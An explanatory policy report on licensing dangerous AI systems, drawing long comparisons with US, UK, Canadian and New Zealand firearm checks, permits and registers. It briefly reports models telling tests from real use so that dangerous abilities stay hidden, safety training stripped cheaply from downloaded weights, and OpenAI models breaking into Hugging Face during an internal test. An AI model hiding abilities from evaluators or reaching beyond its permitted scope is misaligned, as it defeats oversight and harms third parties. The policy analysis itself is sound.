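# Licensing the operation of dangerous AI systems, and whether such licences can be enforced

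## What a licence is and what its enforcers must be able to see

A licence is permission from an authority to do something that is illegal without it. The authority grants it only to applicants who meet set conditions, and can take it away. Governments license drivers, doctors, airlines, banks and, in many countries, people who own firearms. Some researchers and legislators want them to license the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models too. What such a licence could achieve depends a good deal on what an inspector can see. According to mygov.scot's *Your rights if the police stop you while driving*, police in Scotland may stop a car simply to check the driver's documents, and a driver who refuses to stop commits an offence. An inspector can't see a model running on a computer in a locked room. The computer looks like any other and carries no visible registration, and the person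 giving the model instructions may be in another country.

### Licences and their neighbours

Laws on occupations distinguish licensing from registration most clearly. Under the Vermont Statutes (2020), a licensing body grants people with "certain prerequisite qualifications" the right to perform the tasks of an occupation, and anyone who practises without that right breaks the law. Registration is a much lighter duty to enter a person or an object in a record, usually without any test of fitness. *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (National Governors Association, 2022) gives building contractors as a common example. They give the state a name, an address and a description of their services, but need not prove that they are competent.

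An age limit tests one fact about a person and ignores their skill and intentions, as when a shop refuses to sell beer to a fifteen-year-old. The state usually leaves the checking to the shopkeeper, who acts as a gatekeeper, a third party that must check people before serving them. Gun dealers do the same for firearms. A ban, such as the one on smoking inside English pubs, needs no such checks because nobody can qualify. Liability leaves people free to act but makes them pay if they hurt someone, as when a supermarket compensates a customer who slips on a wet floor.

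Licences for AI appeal to some people because they apply before any harm occurs. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) contrasts them with liability, which applies only afterwards. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about regulators who fine companies after the fact. Compensation is a reasonable remedy for a broken wrist, but someone who started an epidemic on purpose could never pay for the harm.

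The name a law gives a scheme does not reliably show whether it is a licence. American states speak of a "certified nurse aide", but the National Governors Association counts the certificate as a licence because in many nursing homes nobody may do the work without it. The Federal Select Agent Program is also a licence in substance, although the law tells most people in the United States who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins to "register". Anderljung and colleagues note that the programme also involves security risk assessments to keep bad actors away from the material, rules for handling it, and inspections. A law that requires AI companies to "register" could likewise create either a licence or a mere register, depending on the conditions it sets.

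Nebraska's code, which the National Governors Association quotes, gives four conditions for licensing an activity: it can do the public enough harm; practitioners work independently, and nobody can supervise them closely; the law can define it clearly; and it does not consist mainly of things that anybody may do. AI fits these conditions awkwardly. A person with a very capable model may be able to do great harm without supervision, which argues for a licence, but the lack of supervision also makes a licence hard to enforce. Doctors work independently too, but their patients can complain. Most of what people do with a model, such as drafting a letter or fixing a spreadsheet, is ordinary activity of the kind the fourth condition excludes.

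### The steps of a licensing regime

Licensing regimes follow roughly the same steps whatever the activity. Lawmakers define what the rule covers, an examiner tests the applicant, and someone marks the object or enters it in a record. Inspectors then watch the activity, courts or regulators punish violations, and the authority withdraws the licence from people who have shown they should not hold it.

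These steps are all familiar from driving, where the definition is easy. A traffic officer can tell a motorcycle from a bus at a glance, so British law can require better eyesight of bus drivers. AI models are harder to tell apart. Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules for "frontier AI models", which they defined as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, but they conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Some regulators instead use the amount of computation that went into training the model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> elementary calculations. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call that measure coarse, because better algorithms keep changing how much ability a given amount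 of computation produces.

The test for an AI licence would also differ from a driving test. The licence could cover an organisation or one of its activities, and the examiner would look at evidence such as the company's protection against theft and the model's performance on trials of its most worrying abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release. Learner drivers also behave better during a test, but their examiner already knows what a car can do, while an AI examiner needs the trials to find that out about a model.

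Punishing violators and withdrawing their licences depend on inspection as much as any other part of licensing does. A disqualified driver can still drive, and most are deterred by the chance of being caught. Larger penalties and more frequent inspections help, but they deter little if a violation leaves no trace.

### Three facts

An enforcer has to establish that someone is operating an AI system, who they are, and what the system is. The operator is the person or organisation answerable for running or directing the system, whether or not they own it.

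A police officer who stops a car can establish all three facts within a minute or two. The car is on a public road, the plate identifies it, and the photograph on the licence identifies the driver. A speed camera records only that a car went too fast and which car it was, so the police must then ask its registered keeper who was driving. If the plate is false, the police know that someone broke the law but have nobody to charge.

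An enforcer who does not know who is operating a system cannot check whether that person has a licence, and does not know where to send a fine. An enforcer who does not know which model is running cannot tell whether the rule applies, since a small harmless model and a very capable one can run on the same hardware. If enforcers do not know that anything is running, they will not begin an inspection, however good their other records are.

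Anderljung and colleagues describe several ways a regulator could get information about AI: voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. These could work well on a company with an office and several hundred employees, but they depend on the regulator already knowing whom to ask, or on the operator having colleagues who might talk. A person running a model alone on a private machine has no auditor and no colleagues.

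### Models, weights and hosts

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Programmers start with a structure full of random numbers, and a training process adjusts those numbers using enormous amounts of text, images or other data. The model's behaviour comes from this training rather than from instructions written line by line. The final numbers are called the model's weights, and for most practical purposes they are the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run it.

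Bengio and colleagues estimate that the heaviest stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing the model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Using the finished weights costs far less. An enforcer therefore has to look for very large buildings to find training runs, but for files to find finished models.

Model weights can spread beyond the people authorised to have them. In February 2023 the American company Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms, so people could get them without applying. Vermont can declare that its licences are not transferable, but that doesn't prevent someone from sending the files to a person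 without a licence.

A hosted model stays on the machines of a company, called the host. People use it over the internet, through a website or an interface that lets their own software send it requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT works this way. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models "open source", though most of their developers keep back the training data and code, and some attach conditions of use. Developers also call those conditions a licence, but they are private terms, and no authority tests the people who accept them.

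Bengio and colleagues set out seven degrees of openness, from a model that outsiders cannot access to one released with its data and code and without restrictions. The most important step for enforcement is when the weights leave the host's machines. Toh and Jain point out that until then, the host can monitor and limit use, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, repair the safeguards or shut the model down. Afterwards it can do none of this to the downloaded copy. Websites that store weights can delete them, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere.

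Owners of the copies also retrain them for new purposes, merge them with other models, compress them and upload the results, so a record of the original soon describes only one of many versions. These changes can remove safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 worth of computing.

This is urgent because downloadable models are already capable. They trail the best closed models by only several months, and by less on some tasks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports a comparison published in December 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had models try to break into simulated company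 networks. Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic, did no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can watch for and block dangerous requests, whereas anyone can download Kimi. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to tamper with it. A successful attack cost about $42 to run.

### Dangerous capabilities

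A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could cause severe harm if someone misused it. The list that Anderljung and colleagues drew up in 2023 includes breaking into networks, helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mass-producing persuasive disinformation, and evading human control. They sensibly count an ability as dangerous only if it makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model, so a chatbot repeating instructions that are already in every library does not qualify. At the time, they thought no model in public use had reached this level.

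By the autumn of 2026, that was harder to say about hacking. On October 21, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, issued an emergency fix for two critical flaws. The flaws were decades old and let an attacker take over a web server without a password, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). An OpenAI model had helped find one of them. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) identified the model as GPT-5.6 Sol and reported that government agencies in the Netherlands and Finland were taking sites offline and that the security company Cloudflare was already seeing early attacks. OpenAI had earlier rated the same model "High" for cybersecurity capability, below its "Critical" threshold, according to *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (Help Net Security, 2026).

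In this case defenders used the model, but OpenAI acknowledged that the same ability can help attackers build their tools. This complicates the design of a licence, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the finder means to fix it or exploit it. An inspection of the model will reveal that skill but not the purpose it serves, which depends on whoever is giving the instructions.

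### Who could hold the licence

A licensing scheme could cover any of four parties: the developer, who trains the model; the publisher, who releases its weights for download; the host, who runs it for others; and the user, a person or organisation that gives it instructions. One company often has several of these roles. OpenAI develops and hosts the models behind ChatGPT, and Meta developed and published its later Llama models. When the original LLaMA leaked, the people who posted the files became its publishers without Meta's permission.

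Developers of the most capable models are the easiest to find, because there are few of them and they need so much hardware. Smith uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how separate licences might fit together. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another before offering the finished model to customers. A company that only rents out machines could also serve as a gatekeeper. Smith notes that the Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 called for cloud companies to check their customers' identities, as banks do under "know your customer" rules.

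Anderljung and colleagues give two reasons to license training, even though the harm comes from use. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies use new models internally long before the public does. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, several of its models, including one it had not yet released, were behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a website that stores and shares AI models. A licence required only at release would have come too late for the unreleased model. Anderljung and colleagues would still reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, and they warn that regulation can strengthen companies that are already dominant.

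A publisher releases a system openly, but only once and irreversibly, so a licence must impose all its checks before publication. A host has a continuing relationship with its customers and can act on what it learns about them. Toh and Jain complain that existing rules tell developers what to do as their models improve but barely address who may use those models. They would leave simple models open to anonymous users, ask for identification as capability rises, and reserve the most capable systems for vetted organisations.

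Such a scheme needs someone who can deny access to unlicensed users. The host can do this for a hosted model, but a person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home is both host and user, so no one else is in a position to stop them from using it without a licence.

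## Checking people who want firearms

American gun dealers need a federal licence and must check a customer before handing over a gun. The FBI has run the national system for these checks since 1998, so there are good figures on how often they stop a sale, and a fair amount is known about how people get around them.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issues the dealer's licence, which isn't hard to get. According to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*, the agency inspected 8,562 applicants for firearms licences that year and turned down 14. Another 2,201 dropped out, some perhaps because they expected a refusal.

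### One purchase, step by step

The buyer fills in a federal form with their name, address, date of birth, height and weight, and answers questions about whether the law bars them from having a gun. The law bars people convicted of felonies (the more serious crimes), fugitives, unlawful drug users and people under certain restraining orders, among others. The dealer looks at the buyer's government photo ID, copies its number onto the form, and contacts the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) by phone or online. In some states the dealer contacts a state agency instead, which often searches the state's own records too, according to the gun-control group Giffords.

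NICS compares the buyer's name and description with three sets of records. The first covers wanted people and protection orders, the second covers arrests for serious crimes, and the third covers everything else that bars a sale, such as some mental health records. In 2015 a check through the call centres took just over two minutes on average. The dealer gets one of three answers. "Proceed" means the search found nothing to bar the sale, and "deny" means the buyer matches a record that bars it. "Delay" means there may be a match and an examiner needs more time, for instance to find out whether an old arrest led to a conviction.

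If three business days pass without an answer, federal law lets the dealer complete the sale. Some states make buyers wait longer, and if a buyer under 21 has a possible problem in their record, the federal wait can extend to ten business days. Dealers can also set stricter policies. *Fast Facts* (2021), from the gun industry's trade association, NSSF, mentions waiting a week or 30 days, or refusing to sell without a "proceed".

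The three-day rule protects eligible buyers from government delays, but it puts other people at risk. In 2015 a problem with a man's records held up his check, and a dealer sold him a gun even though his criminal history made him ineligible. Two months later he used it to murder nine people at a Bible study in a church in Charleston, South Carolina, as the Center for American Progress recounts. A law that makes AI companies check their customers will also have to settle what happens while a check is pending. The host of a model has an easier choice than a gun dealer, because it can let a customer start and cut off access later.

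The FBI keeps working on a delayed check after the deadline. If it then finds that the buyer is ineligible, it calls the dealer. If the dealer has already handed over the gun, ATF has to try to get it back.

NICS handled 25.05 million checks in 2025, down from 26.8 million in 2024, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025*. There were far fewer sales than checks, partly because some states, notably Illinois and Kentucky, use the system to recheck people who already hold permits. The industry's adjusted figure for 2025 was 14.6 million, according to The Shooting Wire (2026). One check can cover several guns, so the adjusted figure is not a count of guns either.

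Giffords puts denials in 2024 at more than 110,000, but the fullest account is for 2023. That year the FBI denied 116,587 transactions, not counting states that run their own checks, according to its *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024). In 3,139 of these cases, the dealer may have handed over the gun before the denial. ATF sent 2,128 such cases to its field offices, including some from the states' own checks.

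Few overdue checks lead to a request to recover a gun. In 2019, 261,312 checks ran past three business days, according to Giffords' *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020), and NSSF counts 2,898 such requests that year, about 1% of the overdue checks. The share of overdue checks that involved ineligible buyers could be higher, because the FBI eventually deletes checks it can't resolve.

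A denial stops one sale and usually has little other effect. Lying on the form is a federal crime, but of the 9,009 cases that reached ATF's field offices in 2023, only 14 had led to an indictment and five to a conviction by the end of the year. A person who fails the check at one shop therefore risks little by looking for a gun elsewhere.

The system also blocks some people who are allowed to buy guns. The FBI received 22,615 appeals in 2023 and had reversed 6,263 denials by the end of the year, most often because fingerprints showed that the buyer was not the person in the record. The check at the counter doesn't use fingerprints, so someone who shares a name and birthday with a criminal may have to prove that they are a different person.

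### Ways around the counter

The simplest way to avoid the check is to buy from someone who isn't a dealer. Federal law requires no licence, records or check of private individuals who occasionally sell guns, though it is a crime to knowingly sell one to someone barred from having it. Gun-control supporters call this a loophole. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* reports the counterargument that Congress exempted these sellers on purpose. In a 2017 study quoted by Beautiful Public Data, 22% of owners who had acquired a gun in the previous two years said they got their latest one without a check. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* counts 21 states, plus the District of Columbia, that extend checks to most private handgun sales.

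In a "straw purchase", a person with a clean record buys a gun for somebody who would fail the background check. Even when the dealer follows the rules and the NICS result is correct, the check covers only the buyer, so better databases don't help. The same trick would work on an AI company that checks whoever opens an account but not whoever uses it. Thieves avoid the check by stealing guns from homes and shops. *The Gun Industry’s Distribution System Is Full of Cracks*, by Smoking Gun, a campaign against gun trafficking, names theft, private resale and straw purchases as the sources of guns on the illegal market. Some people also make guns at home.

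Missing records let ineligible buyers pass background checks. States send their records to the FBI voluntarily, and a 1997 Supreme Court ruling suggests that Congress could not compel them. Giffords cites a 2020 survey in which only 23 states reported that their databases held the final outcome for at least 80% of felony charges. Federal agencies also fail to report some records. The Air Force did not report a veteran's criminal record, and he bought a rifle that he used to kill 26 people at a Texas church in 2017. WWL-TV reported afterwards that ATF had received more than 4,000 requests in 2016 to recover guns from ineligible buyers, the most in ten years.

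### Who checks the dealers

These checks rely on shopkeepers who would earn more by checking less, so ATF inspects them. Its stated goal, according to Smoking Gun, is to visit every licensee once every three years. In fiscal 2025 it made 8,472 compliance inspections among 127,739 licensees, or about one for every fifteen. Nearly 50,000 of those licensees are collectors, but even if ATF had inspected only businesses, it would have reached only about one in nine of them. Its 722 investigators also handle its work on explosives.

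Inspectors found no violations in 4,604 of the 8,472 inspections. Most of the common violations were paperwork failures, but these can hide more serious violations. Inspectors found 14,776 failures to record the contact with NICS on the form, and a blank there may mean that a clerk ran the check but forgot to record it, or that nobody ran it.

Dealers seldom lose their licences. In fiscal 2025, inspectors recommended revocation after 83 inspections, about 1% of the total. A further 881 inspections ended with the dealer surrendering the licence or going out of business, but the figures don't show how many of these dealers were about to lose it and how many were retiring. Revocations had been rising. The Outdoor Wire's *ATF ‘Zero-Tolerance’ Report Shows Imperative of Trump’s Decision to Ditch Policy*, which takes the industry's side, gives 88 in 2022, 157 in 2023 and 195 in 2024. The Trump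 administration then dropped the strict policy behind that rise, and ATF (2025) announced new guidance in May 2025, saying it would promote fairness and consistency. The chance of losing a licence can therefore change considerably without any change in the law.

### Licensing the owner before any purchase

In England and Wales, a buyer needs a police certificate before a dealer may sell them a gun. The police check applicants and grant certificates only to those who have a good reason to have a firearm and can do so without endangering the public. A certificate allows its holder to buy and keep the gun it names, according to the College of Policing.

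The Home Office's *Firearms licensing* (2025) sets out what the police must do, including in Scotland. They search criminal, intelligence and counter-terrorism records. A doctor who has seen the applicant's medical history fills in a form about conditions such as depression, dementia and alcohol abuse, but the police make the decision. The applicant names two referees, who must have known them for at least two years and may not be relatives or police officers. For a first certificate, the police must speak to both referees and visit the applicant at home to see where the guns will be kept. While there, they should normally interview the applicant's partner and the rest of the household without the applicant in the room.

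A database can't hold most of what such a visit may reveal, such as an unlocked cupboard or the fear of a partner who has never called the police. Missing information also counts against the applicant, unlike in the United States. The police should normally refuse an applicant who has lived abroad for more than six months and can't produce a background check from that country, whereas an American dealer may sell after three business days without a reply to the background check.

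The certificate lasts five years. At renewal the police check the records again, ask for a new medical form and decide whether another visit is necessary. The Home Office tells them to find out why an applicant has changed referees. According to Shooting UK, the British Association for Shooting and Conservation objects that there is no evidence that referees reduce risk. It also complains that doctors don't reliably tell the police when a certificate holder's health changes, and wants a compulsory marker on medical records. The second complaint is serious because a holder's health can change a lot in the five years between renewals.

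Home visits are slow and take up a lot of police time, so similar vetting would be practical for only a small number of AI users.

Some American states have a lighter version. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) counts seven that required a permit to buy any firearm in 2022: California, Connecticut, Hawaii, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Rhode Island. Other states have required one only for handguns, as Missouri did until 2007. Buyers there applied in person to the local sheriff, who ran a background check, and the permit was valid for 30 days (Webster, 2022). Private sales required one too.

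In 28 states, at least one kind of permit can replace the background check at the time of sale, according to The Shooting Wire. New Jersey requires both. Where the permit replaces the check, someone who commits a crime after getting the permit can keep buying guns until the state notices, so the repeated checks in Illinois and Kentucky are useful.

### What happened in Connecticut and Missouri

Connecticut began to require permits for handguns in 1995. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Kara Rudolph, Daniel Webster and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared the state with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of states without such a law, chosen to resemble Connecticut before 1995. Over ten years Connecticut had 40% fewer firearm homicides than would be expected from the synthetic control, or about 296 fewer deaths, Governing reported.

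Later estimates were lower. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of such studies, notes that a more conventional comparison of changes in Connecticut with changes elsewhere found a smaller reduction. Alexander McCourt, Webster and colleagues then followed the state to 2017 and estimated a 28% reduction in firearm homicides, along with a 33% reduction in firearm suicides, according to OrthoAtlanta's *Gun Licensing Laws Help Keep Murders, Suicides Down*.

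The gun industry attacked the first study at once in NSSF's *Weak Bloomberg Study Draws Unfounded Conclusions* (2015), which accused the researchers of picking convenient years and variables. The complaint about years has some merit, because the estimate shrank when the period grew, but 28% over 22 years is still a large difference. A more serious problem is that Connecticut's police also increasingly used a separate law to temporarily take guns from people who threatened to harm themselves or others, so some of the difference may be due to that law rather than the permit.

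Missouri made the opposite change when it repealed its permit law in 2007. According to WTVR (2015), Webster and colleagues first found a 23% rise in gun murders when they compared 2007–2010 with 1999–2007. Social Work Today (2015) gives a later Johns Hopkins figure of 25%, and reports that neither state's change affected homicides by other means. McCourt and colleagues, who followed Missouri to 2016, found rises of 47% in firearm homicides and 23.5% in firearm suicides. The effect may have grown as more people bought guns without a permit, but much else could also have changed in the state over nine years. *Association of firearm purchaser licensing laws with intimate partner homicide* reports a 27.6% increase in firearm killings of intimate partners after the repeal.

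Compared with what was expected, killings fell in the state that adopted a permit law and rose in the state that repealed one. Together, the two results are better evidence than either alone, but they still come from only two states. The same study by McCourt and colleagues also shows how much one state's homicide rate can change for other reasons. Maryland began requiring background checks on all handgun sales in 1996, without requiring a permit, and its firearm homicide rate then rose by 17.5%. The checks probably didn't cause that increase.

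### Checks without permits

Researchers studying single states have mostly found no clear effect when a state extends checks to private sales but goes no further. California extended its checks in 1991 and, at about the same time, barred people convicted of violent misdemeanours (lesser crimes) from buying guns. Alvaro Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues compared the state with a synthetic control and found no net change in firearm homicides over the following decade.

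One possible explanation for the Californian result is that records were much worse in the 1990s. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* therefore looked at newer laws. It concluded that extending checks to private sales in the way states now do is not enough to reduce statewide gun homicides significantly.

*A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026) examined gun robberies and serious gun assaults in Colorado, Delaware, Oregon, Vermont and Washington up to 2020, because homicides are rare enough to make small effects hard to detect. On average, gun robberies were 0.5 per 100,000 people higher than predicted without the laws, and gun assaults were 0.4 higher. Both differences are practically zero, but the margins of error were wide. For assaults, the range ran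 from 8.7 below the prediction to 10.9 above, on a typical rate of roughly 40, so the laws could have prevented a fifth of gun assaults without the study detecting it.

Charbonneau and colleagues say the null results may have arisen because buyers did not change what they did. Studies of the number of checks in Colorado, Delaware and Washington suggest that purchasing changed little after the laws took effect. Charbonneau and colleagues also point out that such a law applies to fewer than half of gun transfers, since surveys suggest that people get 28–43% of guns from someone other than a licensed dealer. It does not affect guns people already own.

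Siegel compared laws that require a permit for all guns with laws that require only a universal check at the sale, using data from 48 states from 1976 to 2022 and adjusting for poverty, other crime, imprisonment and several other gun laws. States that began to require a permit had firearm homicide rates 18.3% lower than expected, with a range of uncertainty from 1.9% to 32%. Universal checks without a permit were associated with a rate 3.7% higher, a difference well within chance. Permit laws had no clear association with homicides committed without guns, which suggests that the lower firearm homicide rates were not just part of a general fall in violence.

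States with permit laws already had much lower homicide rates, though, and in half of them the trend before the law differed moderately from the trend elsewhere. Siegel accepts that causation could run the other way, because a permit law may be easier to pass in a state where killings are already falling.

### Why a permit might do more

Siegel suggests two reasons, which are that applicants generally have to deal with the police in person and that the police search state records, which pick up restraining orders and violent misdemeanours better than a federal search alone. Having to apply to the sheriff probably also deters some straw buyers. Someone willing to buy a gun for her boyfriend at a shop counter might hesitate to apply for a permit in front of an officer who may know him. Permits also help honest private sellers, who otherwise have no easy way to tell whether a stranger may own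 a gun, because they can ask to see one.

None of the studies can show which part of a gun permit system matters most, because each state adopts all the parts at once. That makes it hard to know which parts an AI licence should copy. If most of the effect comes from having to apply in person at the sheriff's office, an online form that leads to the same certificate may achieve very little.

The research organisation RAND (2026) has spent a decade grading such studies. In the fifth edition of its review, which draws on 207 of them, RAND reports more confidence than before that permit laws may reduce firearm homicides and total homicides. But according to We Are The Mighty, RAND still finds only "limited" evidence for permits, compared with "moderate" evidence that background checks on dealer sales reduce firearm homicides and that checks on private sales reduce total homicides. RAND's *Effects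 of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) defines "limited" evidence as at least one sound study that found a significant effect, and no equally strong study that contradicts it.

So RAND is more confident about private-sale checks than the single-state studies would suggest, partly because studies pooling many states had different results. Charbonneau and colleagues list four that linked universal checks to lower homicide rates. RAND's grades also measure how solid the evidence is, not how large the effect may be. Permits could easily be more effective than private-sale checks and still have the lower grade, since so few states have ever adopted or repealed them.

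## Registering and tracing firearms

A permit shows that a person may own guns, but usually not which guns they own. A register ties each gun to an owner. Police who find a gun at a crime scene can look up whose it was, and when a court bars someone from having guns, they know which guns to collect. In England and Wales the permit, called a certificate, lists the gun, so the police already have such a record. American police can often trace a gun to a buyer, but they can seldom find out which guns a person owns, because guns there have serial numbers but most are not in a central record of owners.

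### From a serial number to a buyer

When American police find a pistol at a crime scene, they can send its maker, model, calibre and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center. The centre asks the manufacturer which wholesaler bought the pistol, asks the wholesaler which dealer it went to, and asks the dealer for the name on the sales form. The radio station WUTC (2013) reported that this took a lot of phone calls. Many large manufacturers and wholesalers now let the centre search their sales records online by serial number, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025), though the companies keep the records. The centre may trace a gun only for an agency conducting a genuine criminal investigation.

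Dealers who go out of business must send their records to the centre within 30 days. By June 2025 the centre held about 1.3 billion images of records and was receiving 6.8 million more each month, according to ATF's proposed rule *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). Staff cannot search the images for a person's name.

A trace normally ends at the last known retail buyer. Dealers' books don't show whether that buyer later sold the pistol to a neighbour or had it stolen by a burglar. Detectives can ask the buyer, who may have forgotten or may have been a straw purchaser with good reason to lie.

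ATF (2026) reports that roughly 75% of traces give investigators a lead. In fiscal 2024, 464,325 of 614,995 traces identified a purchaser, which is about the same proportion, so a "lead" seems to mean a buyer's name and not necessarily a suspect. The agency says tracing plays a critical part in solving thousands of crimes a year, which is a small number compared with the number of traces.

Tracing works best when the person who committed the crime also bought the gun. In 2022, a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, and left his rifle behind. ATF traced it to Robert Crimo III, whom investigators had not yet connected with the attack, and police arrested him within hours. After a mass shooting near Los Angeles the next year, California's own system found no match for a gun from the scene, but the federal trace identified the suspect. A vehicle registered in his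 name led police to him the following day.

Traces can also expose traffickers. In the Atlanta area, a dealer reported suspicious bulk purchases by young men paying cash. Investigators traced about 116 guns, found other dealers selling the same kinds of weapon, and charged nine people over a scheme to smuggle guns to Mexican cartels. Dealers must report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days, and must report stolen or missing stock within 48 hours. ATF can compare these reports with the traces.

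A trace is more useful if the gun was bought recently, because the gun has had less time to change hands. Police recovered half of the guns that ATF traced to a purchaser between 2017 and 2021 within about three and a half years of purchase. The share recovered within a year rose from 19.3% in 2017 to 32.3% in 2021.

In May 2026, ATF proposed letting dealers destroy sales records after 20 or 30 years, and used the age of the guns to justify the change. Dealers must currently keep these records until they close. The agency argues that old records cost money to store and seldom help. In fiscal 2024, 49,920 successful traces, about 11% of the total, used records more than 20 years old, and 29,377 of those used records more than 30 years old. A 30-year limit would therefore do much less damage than a 20-year one. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, objects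 that the rule could hinder about 50,000 traces a year. The lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, NRA-ILA (2026), replies that criminals mostly get guns from sources that keep no records anyway. That is partly true, but detectives can still learn where a gun left the legal market by tracing it to the first buyer.

### Why the United States has no central register

The tracing system is awkward by design. The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986, as reproduced by Justia, bars federal regulators from requiring dealers to transfer their records to a government facility and from setting up "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions". The same passage preserves the government's authority to ask, during a criminal investigation, what happened to a particular gun. ATF can therefore trace a gun that police have found, even though it may not compile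 a list of gun owners.

Gun-rights groups fear that a government with a list of gun owners would eventually use it to confiscate their guns. Parsons, who writes for the gun-control side, calls this fearmongering and counts four federal provisions against a register. The groups don't think those are enough. NRA-ILA describes the existing dealer records as a "semi-decentralized registry" of law-abiding buyers. That description is partly fair, because the names are all on file somewhere, but an official who wanted a list of gun owners would have to read through the files of tens of thousands of businesses.

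The ban makes licensing harder to enforce. When someone loses the right to have guns, no general federal record shows how many they have. The police can ask them, search the house if they have grounds to, or check state records if the state keeps any.

Federal law makes an exception for a few kinds of weapon, including machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled rifles. Under the National Firearms Act (reproduced by OpenJurist), the maker must register each one, and an owner must get authorisation before transferring it. The authorisation also registers the weapon to its new owner, so the register tracks changes of ownership, which dealers' books can't do. But registration also depends on the government's willingness to enforce it. Williams (2026) reports in *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles* that the department said in October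 2026 it would stop broadly enforcing the registration requirements for silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and certain other guns.

### Canada and New Zealand

Canada had registered handguns since the 1930s, and in 1995 it passed a law that extended registration to ordinary rifles and shotguns ("long guns") and required every gun owner to have a licence. The Department of Justice told Parliament that the programme would cost C$119 million and that fees would cover all but C$2 million. In 2002 the Auditor General, Sheila Fraser, reported that the department now expected to spend more than C$1 billion by 2004–05, more than eight times the original estimate, and to collect about C$140 million in fees. These sums cover the licensing of owners as well as the register, so critics who call the register alone a billion-dollar failure overstate its cost.

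Owners eventually registered about 7 million long guns, but nobody knew how many they had left out. The register could usefully warn police on their way to an address that three rifles were registered there, but they couldn't assume that a house with no record was safe. Police forces consulted the system about 14,000 times a day in 2010. The chiefs of police cited such figures in its defence, while opponents pointed out that many of the queries were automatic, since a routine check of a name or address could trigger one.

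Studies disagreed on whether Canada's gun laws reduced deaths. Caillin Langmann, a Canadian doctor, examined homicides from 1974 to 2008 and found no significant benefit from the laws. Étienne Blais and colleagues, who analysed the provinces over a similar period, associated the 1995 law with fewer homicides. Neither result isolates the effect of the register, since licensing began under the same law. A register also seems unlikely to prevent many killings directly. It might discourage owners from selling to criminals and help police collect guns from people who have lost their licences, but it would rarely deter a man from shooting his wife with his own rifle, since such killers rarely expect to remain unidentified anyway.

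Stephen Harper's Conservative government abolished the long-gun register in 2012 and ordered its records destroyed. Owners still needed a licence, and handguns stayed on a register. Quebec went to court to keep the records for its own residents, lost in the Supreme Court in 2015, and had to start a provincial register from scratch. Gun-rights supporters worry about how a future government might use a register, but a future government can also destroy it, as Harper's did.

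New Zealand went in the other direction, adding a register after decades of licensing owners without recording most of their guns. In March 2019 a man with a licence murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch using guns he had bought legally, and the police had no complete record of what licence holders like him owned. Parliament then passed a law to create the register, which opened in June 2023. Owners have to enter their guns when they do things such as buying or selling one or moving house, and the original timetable gave everyone else until August 2028. This spreads out the work and the cost, but it also makes early enrolment figures hard to interpret, because an owner who has not registered may be refusing to comply or waiting for the deadline.

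### Guns without a dealer or a number

Registers and traces both start with a serial number, which the manufacturer normally puts on the gun. People who make guns at home can leave it off, and police call these guns "ghost guns". According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide ...* (2026), ATF holds that people may make guns for their own use, as long as metal detectors and similar equipment can detect them. ATF also holds that they generally don't need to number these guns unless they are in the business of making guns.

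For years the easiest method was to buy a kit. Federal law treats a gun's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm. Companies therefore sold nearly finished frames with the other parts, and the buyer did the final drilling and filing. Because the sellers did not regard the kit as a gun, they sold it without a serial number or a background check. ATF counts about 45,240 suspected home-made guns that police recovered from potential crime scenes between 2016 and 2021.

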